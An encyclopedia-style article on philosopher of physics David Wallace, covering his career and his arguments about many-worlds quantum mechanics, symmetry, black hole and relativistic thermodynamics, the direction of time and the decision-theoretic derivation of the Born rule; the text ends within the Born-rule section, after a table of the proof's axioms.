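# David Wallace, philosopher of physics: his career, his work on many-worlds quantum mechanics and his review of an AI risk report

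## From physics to philosophy: education, posts and research

David Wallace (born 1976) is a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, where he holds the Mellon chair in philosophy of science. He trained as a physicist at Oxford, moved into philosophy there, and became known for defending the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. He also works on the direction of time, black holes, symmetry and decision theory, and in 2021 he reviewed a report on existential risk from AI. He is not the physicist Sir David Wallace or the novelist David Foster Wallace, though some databases list the novelist's books under his name.

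Since his student days, Wallace has been asking what the world would have to be like if quantum mechanics were true exactly as physicists write it down. The question arises even for a single particle.

### The problem Everett tried to solve

Quantum mechanics describes a thing by its quantum state. If a particle can be on the left, in the state |left⟩, or on the right, in the state |right⟩, then the theory also allows the combined state

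a|left⟩ + b|right⟩

where the numbers a and b are the amplitudes. Physicists call such a combination a superposition. The natural thought is that the particle is in one place or the other and that the state merely expresses our ignorance of which.

Experiments rule out that idea, at least on its own. Wallace explains why in *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a three-hour interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. When electrons travel down only the left-hand path, half of them leave the apparatus by each of two exits, and the same happens with only the right-hand path. If we were merely ignorant of which path each electron took, the split would stay even with both paths open. Yet experimenters can tune the apparatus so that every electron leaves by the same exit, even with only one electron in the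 apparatus at a time. Physicists agree on these results and explain them by interference, in which the contributions from the two paths reinforce each other at one exit and cancel at the other.

Now add a detector whose pointer swings left if the particle is on the left and right if it is on the right. The detector consists of atoms, so quantum mechanics should cover it too. The basic equation of the theory is linear, which means that each part of a superposition evolves as it would have done alone. So the detector must go through this change:

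(a|left⟩ + b|right⟩)|ready⟩ → a|left⟩|points left⟩ + b|right⟩|points right⟩

The pointer ends up in a superposition of pointing both ways, but nobody has ever seen a pointer do that. This is the measurement problem. In practice, physicists get round it by treating the state as a list of possible results, with probabilities |a|² and |b|² (the Born rule), once a superposition reaches everyday size. But no law fixes when to make the switch, and it is hard to see why atoms should behave differently just because they are called a measuring device.

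Some people respond by changing the physics, others by giving up the idea that the theory describes the world. In the 1950s the American physicist Hugh Everett kept the equations unchanged, took them to describe the world, and asked what they imply for a person who looks at the pointer. By the same linear rule, that person goes into a superposition of seeing it point left and seeing it point right. In each part, the person sees a single, sharp pointer. If the person tells a friend, the friend joins the superposition, and soon everything nearby does too. The two parts then no longer affect each other in any way that anyone could detect. Each part is a branch, a roughly classical world in which the detector gave one result.

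Wallace says in the interview that "splitting" describes how the state has changed, much as one might say that a half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light. On his account, it is not an extra law of nature, and there is no exact number of branches. That leaves him with two large problems: what justifies calling these parts of the state worlds, and what probability can mean if every result occurs.

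### Oxford, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh

According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exploring Deep Questions at the Intersection of Philosophy and Physics* (2022), Wallace became interested in physics through popular science, especially a book on interstellar travel that gave the equations along with the ideas. The dates below are from his *Curriculum Vitae*. He took the four-year MPhys at Merton College, Oxford, from 1994 to 1998 and stayed for a doctorate in physics under Artur Ekert, a pioneer of quantum cryptography. His thesis, on the foundations of relativistic quantum theory, passed in April 2002, and that year he worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Centre for Quantum Computation.

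Wallace then became a student again, taking the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, at Magdalen College from 2002 to 2004. He told Wiblin and Harris that he was a physicist with half-philosophical questions, and that because of how academic careers work in Britain and America, a philosophy department looked like the better place to pursue them, at least early on. It also helped that Oxford had a strong group in the philosophy of physics and that he already spent time with its members. During those two years he published "Everett and Structure" and "Everettian Rationality", early versions of the two halves of his later case for many worlds.

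In 2004 he began a second doctorate, in philosophy, under Simon Saunders, and took up a junior research fellowship at Magdalen. A year later he became a permanent tutorial fellow at Balliol College, which delayed his thesis. It passed in September 2010 and had the same title as his 2012 book, *The Emergent Multiverse*. From 2014 he was also Professor in Philosophy of Physics and Balliol's Vice-Master for academic affairs. In 2016, after twenty-two years at Oxford, he left for a professorship at the University of Southern California. He moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 2019, with appointments in Philosophy and in History and Philosophy of Science. He chairs the latter department, according to its 2026 staff list.

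Wallace's physics training still affects how others receive him. He jokes that the most valuable thing about a physics PhD is being able to say truthfully that he has one. He told Wiblin and Harris that physicists often doubt at first that a philosopher knows physics, but that the doubt fades once the conversation becomes technical.

### Teaching and editing

At Oxford, Wallace was for a time closely involved in admissions for the joint degree in physics and philosophy. Each college runs its own admissions, and he wanted an applicant's chances not to depend on the choice of college. Because the subject is small, he also tried to steer candidates towards colleges with enough students in it. He abolished the admissions essay because, he told Wiblin and Harris, it carried little weight in decisions but deterred applicants who had taken only mathematics and science at school. He says he mostly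 wanted stronger students, though the change can also be presented as a reform for fairness. When Wiblin credited him with moving weight from interviews to a written test, he declined the credit and defended the interviews, which he compared to an oral exam. In one interview question, he asked for the probability of rolling two sixes and then asked what that probability statement means.

Since 2022 he has been the first editor-in-chief of *Philosophy of Physics*, an open-access journal of the Philosophy of Physics Society. Its first issue came out in November 2023 (LSE, 2023). *Philosophy of Physics journal launched* (Brading, 2022) quotes him on its intended scope, which runs from rigorous mathematical physics to metaphysics and history. His own writing has a similar range. He wrote *Philosophy of Physics: A Very Short Introduction* (2021) for beginners, and his 2026 papers include one on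 the quantum mechanics of cosmology and one on what makes a pattern in nature real.

### Galileo's ship and Faraday's cage

Katherine Brading, an associate editor of that journal, is one of the philosophers Wallace has disagreed with in print. Their disagreement is about symmetries, which are changes that leave the physics the same. For example, Galileo observed that no experiment in a closed cabin can show whether a ship is at rest or moving smoothly. But anyone who opens a window and looks at the shore can see the difference, because only the ship's motion has changed.

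Changing velocity is a "global" symmetry, since the same change must apply everywhere. Modern physics also has "local" symmetries, where the change may vary from point to point. The usual view was that local symmetries have no equivalent of Galileo's ship. The argument was that applying a local symmetry to each part of the world amounts to applying one to the whole, which only redescribes the same situation.

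Greaves and Wallace (2011) disagree in *Empirical consequences of symmetries*. Hilary Greaves was then, like Wallace, a philosopher at Oxford. Their simplest argument is that in a theory with local symmetries, the global symmetries are special cases of the local ones, so it cannot be true that every global symmetry has observable consequences and no local one does. They also give the example of Michael Faraday, who sat in a metal cage with charge on its walls and could find no trace of the charge with candles or electrometers. Charging the cage raises the electric potential inside it, and shifts of potential are among the local symmetries of electromagnetism, so the cage looks very much like Galileo's ship.

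Richard Healey, who had himself raised the puzzle of the cage, thought that the likeness between the ship and the cage fails at a crucial point. Greaves and Wallace accept that the two differ, but in another respect, which has nothing to do with the distinction between global and local symmetries. They do not say where Healey's argument goes wrong, only that it must if theirs is right. Their logical point seems to me hard to escape, but it shows only that some local symmetries have visible counterparts. Determining which ones do takes the longer analysis of subsystems and their boundaries that fills most of the paper.

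### Heat in black holes and moving bodies

In *The case for black hole thermodynamics, Part I*, Wallace (2017) writes that he initially shared some of the outsiders' scepticism about whether black holes have a temperature and an entropy, but ended up convinced that they do.

The claim grew out of a resemblance. For an ordinary body that keeps its volume and composition, a small change in energy U equals temperature times the change in entropy S. For a black hole without spin or charge, in units that set the constants of nature to one, general relativity gives a matching law for its mass M:

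ordinary body: dU = T dS

black hole: dM = (κ/8π) dA

Here A is the area of the hole's surface and κ is the strength of gravity there. The area, like entropy, never decreases. Black holes also settle into equilibrium after a disturbance, and the gravitational waves that the LIGO observatory reported in 2016 fit the predictions of how they do so.

But thermodynamics is largely about how bodies interact, and there the resemblance fails. A black hole without quantum effects emits nothing. If it is placed in a box of radiation, it absorbs all the radiation, however cold, so the only temperature it can consistently have is absolute zero. No heat can pass from one such hole to another. Wallace concludes that the classical analogy is purely formal, though he notes that the philosopher Erik Curiel disagrees.

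Quantum theory fixes the failure. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit thermal radiation at temperature κ/2π, so they can exchange heat with their surroundings as other objects do. With that temperature, the second law above gives an entropy equal to a quarter of the area. In companion papers, Wallace argues that a black hole evaporates much as other hot objects cool, without destroying information.

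Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, and there is little prospect that anyone will. Wallace's case for it rests on at least five separate derivations that agree and on laboratory systems in which physicists have confirmed a close analogue. This is strong evidence that the radiation follows from quantum field theory in curved spacetime, but weaker evidence that it exists, since the derivations all rely on that theory. Wallace concedes that the theory has not passed the precision tests that flat-space quantum field theories have.

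Part of the philosophical resistance came from a suspicion that temperature itself makes no clear sense in relativity. Physicists have argued since the 1950s over whether a fast-moving body is hotter or colder than the same body at rest. Wallace (2023), in *On relativistic thermodynamics*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, maintains that the question needs no new theory. Textbook thermodynamics already defines temperature as the rate at which energy changes with entropy while all other conserved quantities stay fixed. A moving body conserves momentum p as well as energy, so momentum goes on the list. With the speed of light set to one and the volume left out, the argument is short:

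1. For a body with velocity v, the general law reads dU = T dS + v·dp.
2. Entropy is the same for all observers, so it can depend only on the rest mass M, and dM = T₀ dS, where T₀ is the temperature at rest.
3. Relativity relates rest mass to energy and momentum by dM = γ(dU − v·dp), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²).
4. Combining the last two gives dU = (T₀/γ) dS + v·dp, so T = T₀/γ.

A moving body is colder, as Planck and Einstein first said. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the Lorentz factor γ is 1.25, so a body at 500 kelvin in its own frame is at 400 kelvin in the frame where it is moving. Each of two identical bodies in relative motion is therefore colder in the other's frame. Wallace answers this apparent paradox by arguing that a transfer of pure energy in one frame is a transfer of energy and momentum in the other, and that once both observers count the momentum, they agree on the change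 in entropy.

The argument has not ended the dispute. *Relativistic transformation of temperature revisited* (2026) concludes that a moving observer always infers a higher temperature, but it defines temperature differently, through the energy density that the observer would measure. Wallace's paper allows for several such quantities. One is the rate at which energy changes with entropy at constant velocity, which would be 625 kelvin in the case above. He regards calling any of them "temperature" as a change of vocabulary. He is probably right about the standard definition, but he admits that it has limited practical use for moving bodies, which may be why people keep looking for another.

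### Why time has a direction

The basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, yet ice melts in a warm drink and never re-forms. No one can derive an asymmetry from purely symmetric premises, so explaining this one requires a further premise. Most people who have looked for it settle on a claim about the beginning of the universe. The philosopher David Albert gave this premise its usual name, the Past Hypothesis. It is commonly taken to say that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy, which looks highly improbable.

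Wallace thinks that this picks out the wrong feature. He makes the case most plainly in a 2014 talk, *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis*, which starts from how physicists derive one-way laws. To describe a gas of some 10²³ particles, physicists keep a few averages, such as the density in each cubic micron, and treat everything else as noise. They get an equation for the averages alone that runs in only one direction of time.

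The method cannot work for every starting state. If a gas spreads through a room and the motion of every particle is then exactly reversed, the gas will gather back into its corner, and the equation for the averages will be wrong. Such states exist, but they require extremely delicate correlations between particles, so the derivation assumes that the gas did not start in one. This is easy to accept for a gas in a laboratory, because the earlier processes that prepared it would have had to be just as delicately arranged to produce such a state. Tracing those processes back leads to the assumption that the first state of the universe had no such correlations.

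Wallace accepts that the early universe had low entropy, and that its large-scale condition corresponded to a tiny fraction of the possible states. But he denies that this explains why the one-way laws hold, and his argument does not use it. As he pointed out to Wiblin and Harris, the fact that a universe starts far from equilibrium does not imply that it won't move even further away.

Albert, who was in the audience, replied that his hypothesis is meant to organise all our inferences about past and future, a larger task that may also require the large-scale condition. Wallace did not disagree. The physicist Carlo Rovelli asked whether everyone had already known this since Boltzmann. Wallace answered, almost seriously, that a philosopher of physics should "tell people the physics they know and then say that it's profound". According to Wallace's *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*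 (2023), Albert has since conceded the narrower point that grounding the direction of time requires only an assumption about the fine detail of the first state.

In that later paper, due to appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Wallace examines what cosmology implies about the first state. Albert's scheme needs a large-scale condition and a probability distribution over all the detailed states compatible with it. Wallace argues that current cosmology, which includes an early burst of rapid expansion, instead supports one definite quantum state, the local quantum vacuum, leaving no range of states to assign probabilities to. The probabilities that physicists use in the theory of heat would then all be quantum probabilities, which Wallace takes to be facts about branches.

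## How many worlds emerge from one quantum state

The laws of quantum theory describe quantum states and how they change, but worlds do not appear in them. In 1990 the physicist Adrian Kent raised this as an objection to many-worlds theories. He argued that a superposition may look like two worlds side by side, but that interpreting it this way goes beyond the axioms.

There is a further difficulty, because the mathematics allows many ways of dividing up the same state. Take a cat in the superposition a|alive⟩ + b|dead⟩, and define two new states, |+⟩ = (|alive⟩ + |dead⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|alive⟩ − |dead⟩)/√2. The cat's state is then also

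((a + b)/√2)|+⟩ + ((a − b)/√2)|−⟩

This is just as correct, but neither part looks like a world anyone could live in. The preferred-basis problem is the question of what determines which states count as worlds.

Some of Everett's followers answered by adding to the theory. In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch added extra physics to define the worlds, and others added a theory of consciousness. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, replies that if the physics really has to change, there are less extravagant ways to change it. His own argument adds nothing:

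1. Quantum theory, with its equations unchanged, describes the physical world.
2. Decoherence, a process that follows from those equations, makes some parts of the quantum state evolve independently of one another.
3. Each of those parts has the structure of a roughly classical world.
4. A structure is a real thing if describing matters in terms of it explains and predicts well enough.
5. So there are many worlds.

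He first argued this way in *Everett and Structure* (2002) and developed the argument at length in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012).

### How the parts stop affecting one another

Suppose that a grain of dust is in a superposition of being here and being there, with air around it. Molecules bounce off the grain differently in the two cases, so the state becomes

a|here⟩|air₁⟩ + b|there⟩|air₂⟩

Write ψ₁(x) and ψ₂(x) for the amplitudes, in the two cases, of finding the grain at a point x. The probability of finding it there is then

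|aψ₁(x)|² + |bψ₂(x)|² + 2 Re[a\*b ψ₁\*(x)ψ₂(x) ⟨air₁|air₂⟩]

where Re means the real part of a complex number. The first two terms are what we would expect if the grain were simply in one place or the other. The last term is the interference. It contains the overlap ⟨air₁|air₂⟩, which is 1 if the air is in the same state either way and 0 if the two states of the air are perfectly distinguishable. If each collision leaves an overlap of 0.99, a thousand collisions leave 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Some interference remains, but far too little for anyone to notice.

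In effect, the air records where the grain is. Light and background radiation do the same, so decoherence is unavoidable for anything as large as a cat. After that, a physicist can predict the future of each part of the state without considering the others.

Independence alone does not make a part of the state look like a world, so Wallace turns to detailed models of decoherence with realistic surroundings, such as the microwave radiation that fills space. The parts that emerge are wave packets with fairly definite positions and momenta, and they move approximately as classical mechanics predicts, though chaotic systems need a more careful treatment. A state with many such packets behaves like many separate classical systems.

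Wallace rejects the idea of turning this into a new law, on which the state collapses to a single part whenever decoherence occurs. Decoherence is only ever approximate, and a fundamental law should be exact. Decoherence is also too permissive, because a great many of the possible ways to draw the line between a system and its surroundings pick out histories that are nothing like classical ones. So decoherence does not solve the preferred-basis problem by itself.

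### Tigers, phonons and cats

Tigers do not appear in the laws of physics either, but nobody concludes that they are illusions. Wallace asks how one would study the way tigers hunt. In principle, one could solve about 10³⁵ equations for the molecules in an Indian national park, but even a perfect simulation would only reproduce what happens there without explaining it. The explanation comes from zoology, which describes the park in terms of tigers, deer and camouflage.

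He draws a rule from such cases, which he calls Dennett's criterion after the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this rule, a large-scale object is a pattern in smaller things, and whether the pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially for explaining and reliably predicting.

Physics has many such patterns. Vibrations in a crystal behave like particles, which physicists call phonons. Physicists can create phonons, scatter other particles off them and sometimes time their flight. If a phonon decays too quickly, it no longer behaves like a particle and the description stops being useful, but there is no exact lifetime at which phonons cease to exist. Kent had demanded an explicit, precise rule for picking out worlds. Wallace replies in *Everett and Structure* that no one asks for such a rule for phonons or mountains.

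The same paper applies the criterion to Schrödinger's cat. At noon, a device in the cat's box measures an unstable nucleus and releases poison if the nucleus has decayed. If the nucleus definitely has not decayed, we can predict from what we know about cats that this one will probably stay asleep. If it definitely has, we can predict that the cat will jump back and then die. If the nucleus is in a superposition, the linearity of the theory guarantees that both sequences happen, each in its own part of the state. In each part, the only workable way to predict events is to talk about a cat, so there are two cats, one alive and one dead, rather than a single cat in an indefinite condition. The change from one cat to two doesn't happen at an exact moment, but it finishes far faster than anything a cat can do.

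Wallace uses this to answer the preferred-basis problem. The surroundings record the difference between |alive⟩ and |dead⟩, so stable patterns with their own regularities form in each of those states but not in |+⟩ or |−⟩.

In his 2012 book, Wallace replaces the tiger example with a definition. Theory A "instantiates" theory B in some domain if a fairly simple map turns every history that obeys A's laws into one that obeys B's. He then argues that quantum theory instantiates classical mechanics many times over.

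The weak point of Dennett's criterion is its reliance on usefulness, which Mulder (2024), in *The Classical Stance*, lists among three assumptions behind the criterion that are not philosophically neutral. Wallace calls his choice of where to divide system from surroundings "fairly unprincipled", but justifies it by what it reveals. He also points out that a tiger is real enough to a deer, whatever zoologists find convenient. He no longer relies on the criterion alone. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), which appeared in a 2026 volume on Dennett, Wallace argues that real patterns are only part of the answer. He thinks the rest is structural realism, the view that mathematical structure comes first and talk of objects second.

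### Why nobody can count the branches

Branching happens whenever something magnifies a small superposition to the scale at which decoherence takes effect. Laboratory experiments do this, and so does radiation when it causes a mutation in a cell. The most common cause is chaos. In the atmosphere, for example, tiny differences grow until different branches have different weather.

Branching does not happen in discrete steps, and the number of branches depends on how finely one describes the world. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) imagines a description with 100 branches that becomes one with 10,000 at a finer scale. At still finer scales interference eventually returns, but at no sharp point, so there is no finest description and no correct number of branches. The combined weight (squared amplitude) of all the branches that share some large-scale feature stays nearly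 fixed. For example, the branches in which it is sunny tomorrow might have a total weight of 0.7, though no one could say how many there are.

Wallace offers a picture to make this less strange:

- Imagine a flat universe, a very thin slab of matter with living creatures in it, in which all the forces act along the slab.
- Stack thousands of such slabs without letting them interact. There are now many worlds, and it is easy to count them.
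- Add a weak force that reaches two or three slabs up and down. The creatures can detect their neighbours, but each slab is still a world of its own.
- Now make that force as strong as the forces within a slab and let it reach several thousand slabs. Creatures evolve whose bodies extend through many slabs, and the boundaries between slabs cease to matter.

Events hundreds of thousands of slabs away still make no difference to a creature. A scientist could usefully divide the stack into thick layers and study what happens in each. Those events would be real even though the exact choice of layers was arbitrary.

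In *Demystifying the multiverse*, the philosopher Alastair Wilson (2013) admires Wallace's book but hesitates over this claim. He can accept a huge number of cats but finds it harder to accept an indefinite number, and he complains that Wallace ignores what metaphysicians have written about vagueness. Wallace's comparison with mountains makes the claim sound milder than it is. Two surveyors who disagree about where one mountain ends will still count roughly the same number of mountains, whereas two equally good counts of branches can differ a hundredfold. Wallace's comparison with experiences is closer. You had many experiences yesterday and could list the important ones, but there is no answer to how many you had.

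### Does decoherence assume probability?

The calculation for the dust grain treated squared amplitudes as probabilities, so a critic could call Wallace's argument circular. He needs decoherence to establish branches before he can argue, in the second half of his case, that squared amplitudes function as probabilities. If his only reason for ignoring the leftover interference is that it is improbable, he has assumed what he means to prove.

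Wallace replies that decoherence is a physical process that can be defined without mentioning probability. The system's surroundings record its state, and the parts of the state then evolve independently. The mathematics partly supports him. Quantum evolution never changes the size of a state, so a small leftover stays small, whether or not size is interpreted as probability. An engineer can likewise neglect a ripple on a large wave without thinking the ripple unlikely.

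That answers the charge for branches of ordinary weight. It is less convincing for branches of extremely low weight, because a leftover that is tiny compared with the whole state may be large compared with such a branch. The branch might then have no stable structure at all. Dismissing those cases as unimportant does seem to require something very like the idea that low weight means low probability.

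### The book and Maudlin's objection

*The Emergent Multiverse* is 530 pages long and has three parts, on worlds, probability and the consequences of accepting the theory. Between the parts, Wallace debates an imaginary critic. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews judged that nobody had done more over the previous dozen years to defend and advance the Everett interpretation. In their *Essay Review* of the book, Bacciagaluppi and Ismael credit Simon Saunders with bringing decoherence into the Everettian argument in the early 1990s and Wallace with fully developing the theme of emergence. They consider his account of emergence a radical improvement on older ideas of reduction, but they doubt his claim that our everyday ways of thinking would survive the theory more or less intact.

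In 2013 the book won the Lakatos Award, a £7,500 prize for outstanding contributions to the philosophy of science. Wallace shared it with Laura Ruetsche of the University of Michigan, whose *Interpreting Quantum Theories* appeared in 2011 (LSE, 2013).

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, reviewed *The Emergent Multiverse* in the journal *Noûs* in 2014. In a passage quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, he recommended it to anyone interested in the Everett theory. But he is also the most vocal critic of the book's picture of reality, and objects that a quantum state alone does not yield tables and cats.

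Maudlin thinks that a physical theory should specify exactly what exists and how it behaves. The theory can be tested against experiment through the positions of large objects, which are collections of small things located in space. A quantum state is not obviously located in space, because the wavefunction for N particles is spread over an abstract space of 3N dimensions. Something in that abstract space may change in step with the way a cat would move, but Maudlin thinks this is not enough for a cat to exist.

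In *Decoherence and Ontology*, Wallace answers one version of this worry, that the quantum state merely simulates a classical world. He argues that a simulated tiger differs from a real one because real tigers can't interact with it, only with the computer that runs the simulation. But if everything we have ever encountered is a pattern in the quantum state, there is no separate class of real things to contrast with simulated ones. He adds that physicists have never objected to this kind of discovery. For example, solid matter turned out not to be continuous, and several theories of quantum gravity treat space as emergent.

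In the book he also addresses the worry about location more directly. He and Chris Timpson propose that the quantum state assigns properties to regions of ordinary space-time. The drawback is that the properties of two regions taken separately do not determine the properties of the two together.

Wallace and Maudlin disagree about whether structure is enough. Wallace holds that all observation is of structure, so nobody could have evidence for anything more, and Maudlin denies it. No experiment will settle this, but Wallace's standard fits better with physics as physicists practise it, since even a proton consists of quarks only in a loose sense. Wallace has since returned to the general question with Eleanor Knox, whose graduate work he helped to supervise. Their article "Functionalism fit for physics", due to appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*, is named after functionalism, the view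 that something is a table, or a world, because of the role it plays.

### Why the sky is blue

Critics of many worlds usually want to change the physics. Bohmian mechanics, which goes back to Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, adds particles that always have definite positions and follow paths that depend on the quantum state. Collapse theories change the basic equation so that large superpositions collapse at random to one result.

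Wallace objected early on that Bohmian mechanics does not get rid of the other worlds, because the quantum state still contains all the cat-like patterns, including those where there are no Bohmian particles. He endorsed Deutsch's description of such theories as "parallel-universes theories in a state of chronic denial". The objection has force only for someone who already accepts Dennett's criterion, which followers of Maudlin do not accept.

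Wallace later raised an objection that does not depend on the criterion. In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022, final version 2023), he argues that the rivals fail to account for most of the evidence. Physicists have worked out both kinds of theory for slow particles without radiation. But the sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red, and calculating exactly how blue it is requires a quantum theory of light. Such a theory is part of quantum field theory, which also covers particle creation and high energies. Wallace argues that no one has extended either rival to a realistic field theory in which particles and fields interact.

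The gap is wider than it sounds, because both rivals have to account for the measuring device as well as the thing measured. When electrons pass through two slits and hit a phosphor screen, the theory of slow particles covers the electrons but not the flash of light the screen gives off. Wallace examined eight experiments that Maudlin had used to explain quantum mechanics and found that neither rival can reproduce any of them as he describes it. The original version of the Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which a beam of silver atoms splits in two and builds up visible deposits, is probably one of their few complete successes.

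The extension is hard because both rivals give position a special role. That works for slow particles, because position appears in the basic laws and a pointer's position is an average over its particles. In quantum field theory, particles are approximate patterns. An electron's charge and mass depend on the energy at which one studies it, and a description in terms of quarks gives way at lower energies to one in terms of protons and other particles. So a Bohmian can either add exact values for something fundamental, with no guarantee that they will match the positions of pointers, or add positions for the particles we observe. The second option puts an approximate notion into the basic laws, and the theory's purpose was to remove such notions.

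Some defenders deny that there is a gap. The physicist Jean Bricmont wrote in 2016 that Bohmian models already recover all the predictions of the usual field theories. Wallace challenges anyone who thinks so to calculate how electrons scatter off positrons, including the first quantum correction, and follow the result through to a visible record. He says no one has done this for even one prediction. *Some Things I Have Learned From Detlef Dürr* (2024) argues more modestly that a theory as clear as Bohm's shows where the problems of field theory lie and lets physicists work on them one at a time, for instance by adding particle creation. *Quantum statistical mechanics from a Bohmian perspective* (2023) drops the demand for exactness and treats Bohmian mechanics, like every other theory we have, as valid only in some conditions. This avoids the dilemma but gives up much of the theory's original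 advantage over Wallace's approximate worlds.

Craig Callender replied in 2020 that the Everett interpretation extends so easily to new physics because it adds so little to the equations, and that adding so little also causes its problems. He compared an Everettian who boasts of the extension to a thief who brags about how little work the theft took. Wallace answers that generations of physicists did the work by developing the unmodified theory. He also points out that even if the Everett interpretation failed completely, Bohmian mechanics would still not predict the magnetism of the electron.

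Both points are fair, but Callender's limits what the argument from field theory can show. The argument establishes that the rivals are unfinished. It favours many worlds only if the quantum state really does contain pointers and people who read them, which Maudlin disputes. Wallace sets such problems aside in the paper for the sake of argument, and he accepts that anyone who thinks the Everett interpretation is incoherent has good reason to keep working on an alternative.

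Wallace also does not think that physicists can avoid the issue by treating the quantum state only as a tool for predicting measurements. Modern quantum theory describes the measuring devices too. In cosmology, the subject of his 2026 article "Interpreting the Quantum Mechanics of Cosmology", nothing outside the system can measure it.

*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* sets out how Wallace could still be wrong. He may have misdescribed modern quantum theory. There may be another way to read the unmodified equations, such as Carlo Rovelli's, in which no single description of the world holds from every point of view. Or quantum mechanics may fail for large objects. Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, for example, have proposed that gravity causes superpositions to collapse. Experiments have ruled out many versions of the collapse theories, and Wallace thinks further experiments may refute or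 vindicate the whole class within a few decades.

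## Deriving probability from rational choice

Suppose Wallace is right about branches, and a physicist is about to measure a particle whose amplitudes for "up" and "down" are √(2/3) and √(1/3). The Born rule gives "up" a probability of 2/3. But both results will happen, and the physicist may know the quantum state perfectly, so it is hard to see what could make one result twice as probable as the other.

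The branches have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and weights obey the same arithmetic as probabilities. Wallace has some sympathy with people who would simply call the weights probabilities, since nobody asks why the quantity physicists call length "is" length. But calling them probabilities doesn't explain what that means. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace (2005) imagines a rule that the "sqwerdleflunkicity" of a result equals its weight, which nobody can use because the word has no meaning. Long-run frequencies don't give "probability" a meaning either. In a long series of measurements, the branches with the wrong frequencies have a tiny total weight, but anyone who ignores them for that reason has already assumed that low weight means low probability.

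### Deutsch's question

In 1999 David Deutsch asked how someone should bet on the results of a measurement if they know that every result will occur. The bettor has to weigh a gain for the later selves who see "up" against a loss for those who see "down". Wallace argues that caring about these later selves is no stranger than caring about your one future self in ordinary life, who is also you only because of how that person is connected to you now. If rationality required the bettor to treat a weight of 2/3 exactly as other people treat a 2/3 chance, weight would function as probability, which Deutsch called deriving a "tends to" from a "does".

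Ordinary decision theory does not require personal probabilities to match known chances. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But his conditions allow almost any probabilities, so someone can assign 99/100 to heads on an apparently fair coin without breaking them. Most philosophers add a separate principle that personal probabilities should match known chances. Deutsch claimed he could prove the match in a branching universe.

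Deutsch's proof used strong principles, such as the rule that if two games always pay opposite amounts, their values must add up to zero. It also wasn't obvious where the proof needed many worlds. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002), Wallace analysed the argument at length, and "Everettian Rationality" (2003) identified an unstated premise, that an agent does not care which physical procedure carries out a given measurement. The 2005 paper, published in a journal in 2007, used much weaker principles. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), Wallace derived the unstated premise from other axioms. The central chapters on probability in *The Emergent Multiverse* are based on this proof, and the result is now known as the Deutsch–Wallace theorem.

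### The proof in numbers

Start with equal amplitudes. One bet pays a prize on "up" and the other pays the same prize on "down". After the measurement the states are

bet on up: (|up⟩|paid⟩ + |down⟩|unpaid⟩)/√2

bet on down: (|down⟩|paid⟩ + |up⟩|unpaid⟩)/√2

Now let the later self in each branch destroy every record of the result and keep only the prize, or the lack of one. Both bets then end in the same state:

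(|blank⟩|paid⟩ + |blank⟩|unpaid⟩)/√2

The argument runs as follows:

1. Erasing the record changes nothing that the later selves care about, so they are indifferent to it.
2. The agent should therefore value each bet the same with or without the erasure.
3. With the erasure, the two bets produce the same physical state, so the agent should value them alike.
4. So the agent should be indifferent between betting on "up" and betting on "down".

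With unequal amplitudes the third step fails, because the larger amplitude would go with the prize in one bet and with no prize in the other. So take weights of 2/3 and 1/3, with the prize on the heavier branch:

√(2/3)|up⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|unpaid⟩

The later self who sees "up" measures a second particle, with equal amplitudes and nothing at stake. Since √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), the state becomes

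√(1/3)|up, first⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|up, second⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|unpaid⟩

There are now three branches of equal weight, and the bettor wins the prize in two of them. By the first argument, it does not matter which two. The original bet is therefore worth the same as one that wins on two of three equally weighted results.

In the general proof, the agent splits the branches of each bet in the proportions of the other. If one bet pays on branches of weight 0.4 and 0.3, and another on a single branch of weight 0.7, the agent can split the single branch in the ratio four to three, so that both bets pay on branches of the same weights. The agent's preference between bets therefore depends only on the total weight of the branches that yield each reward, and given two possible rewards, the agent always prefers the bet with more weight on the better one.

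The last step is to define utilities. The best reward has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. A middling reward has utility 0.4 if the agent is indifferent between it and a bet with weight 0.4 on the best reward and 0.6 on the worst. Suppose another bet has weight 0.5 on the best reward, 0.25 on the middling one and 0.25 on the worst. Replacing the middling reward with its equivalent bet gives the best reward a total weight of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is the original bet's expected utility, with weights in place of probabilities.

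### What an agent has to accept

The full proof has ten axioms. Four concern what the agent can do and six concern what the agent prefers.

| Axiom | What it requires | Part in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | The agent can always give all later selves any chosen reward | Supplies bets to compare |
| Branching availability | The agent can always make a measurement with any chosen weights | Splits branches |
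| Erasure | For two situations with the same reward, there are acts that bring both to exactly the same state | Removes the record |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts close enough to it | Minor |
| Ordering | Preferences form a consistent ranking | Links the steps |
| Diachronic consistency | If all later selves prefer one continuation, so does the agent now | Main |
| Macrostate indifference | Microscopic differences within a large-scale condition do not matter | Minor |
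| Branching indifference | Splitting that leaves rewards unchanged does not matter | Main |
| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that result | Main |
| Solution continuity | A preference survives small enough changes to the acts | Minor |

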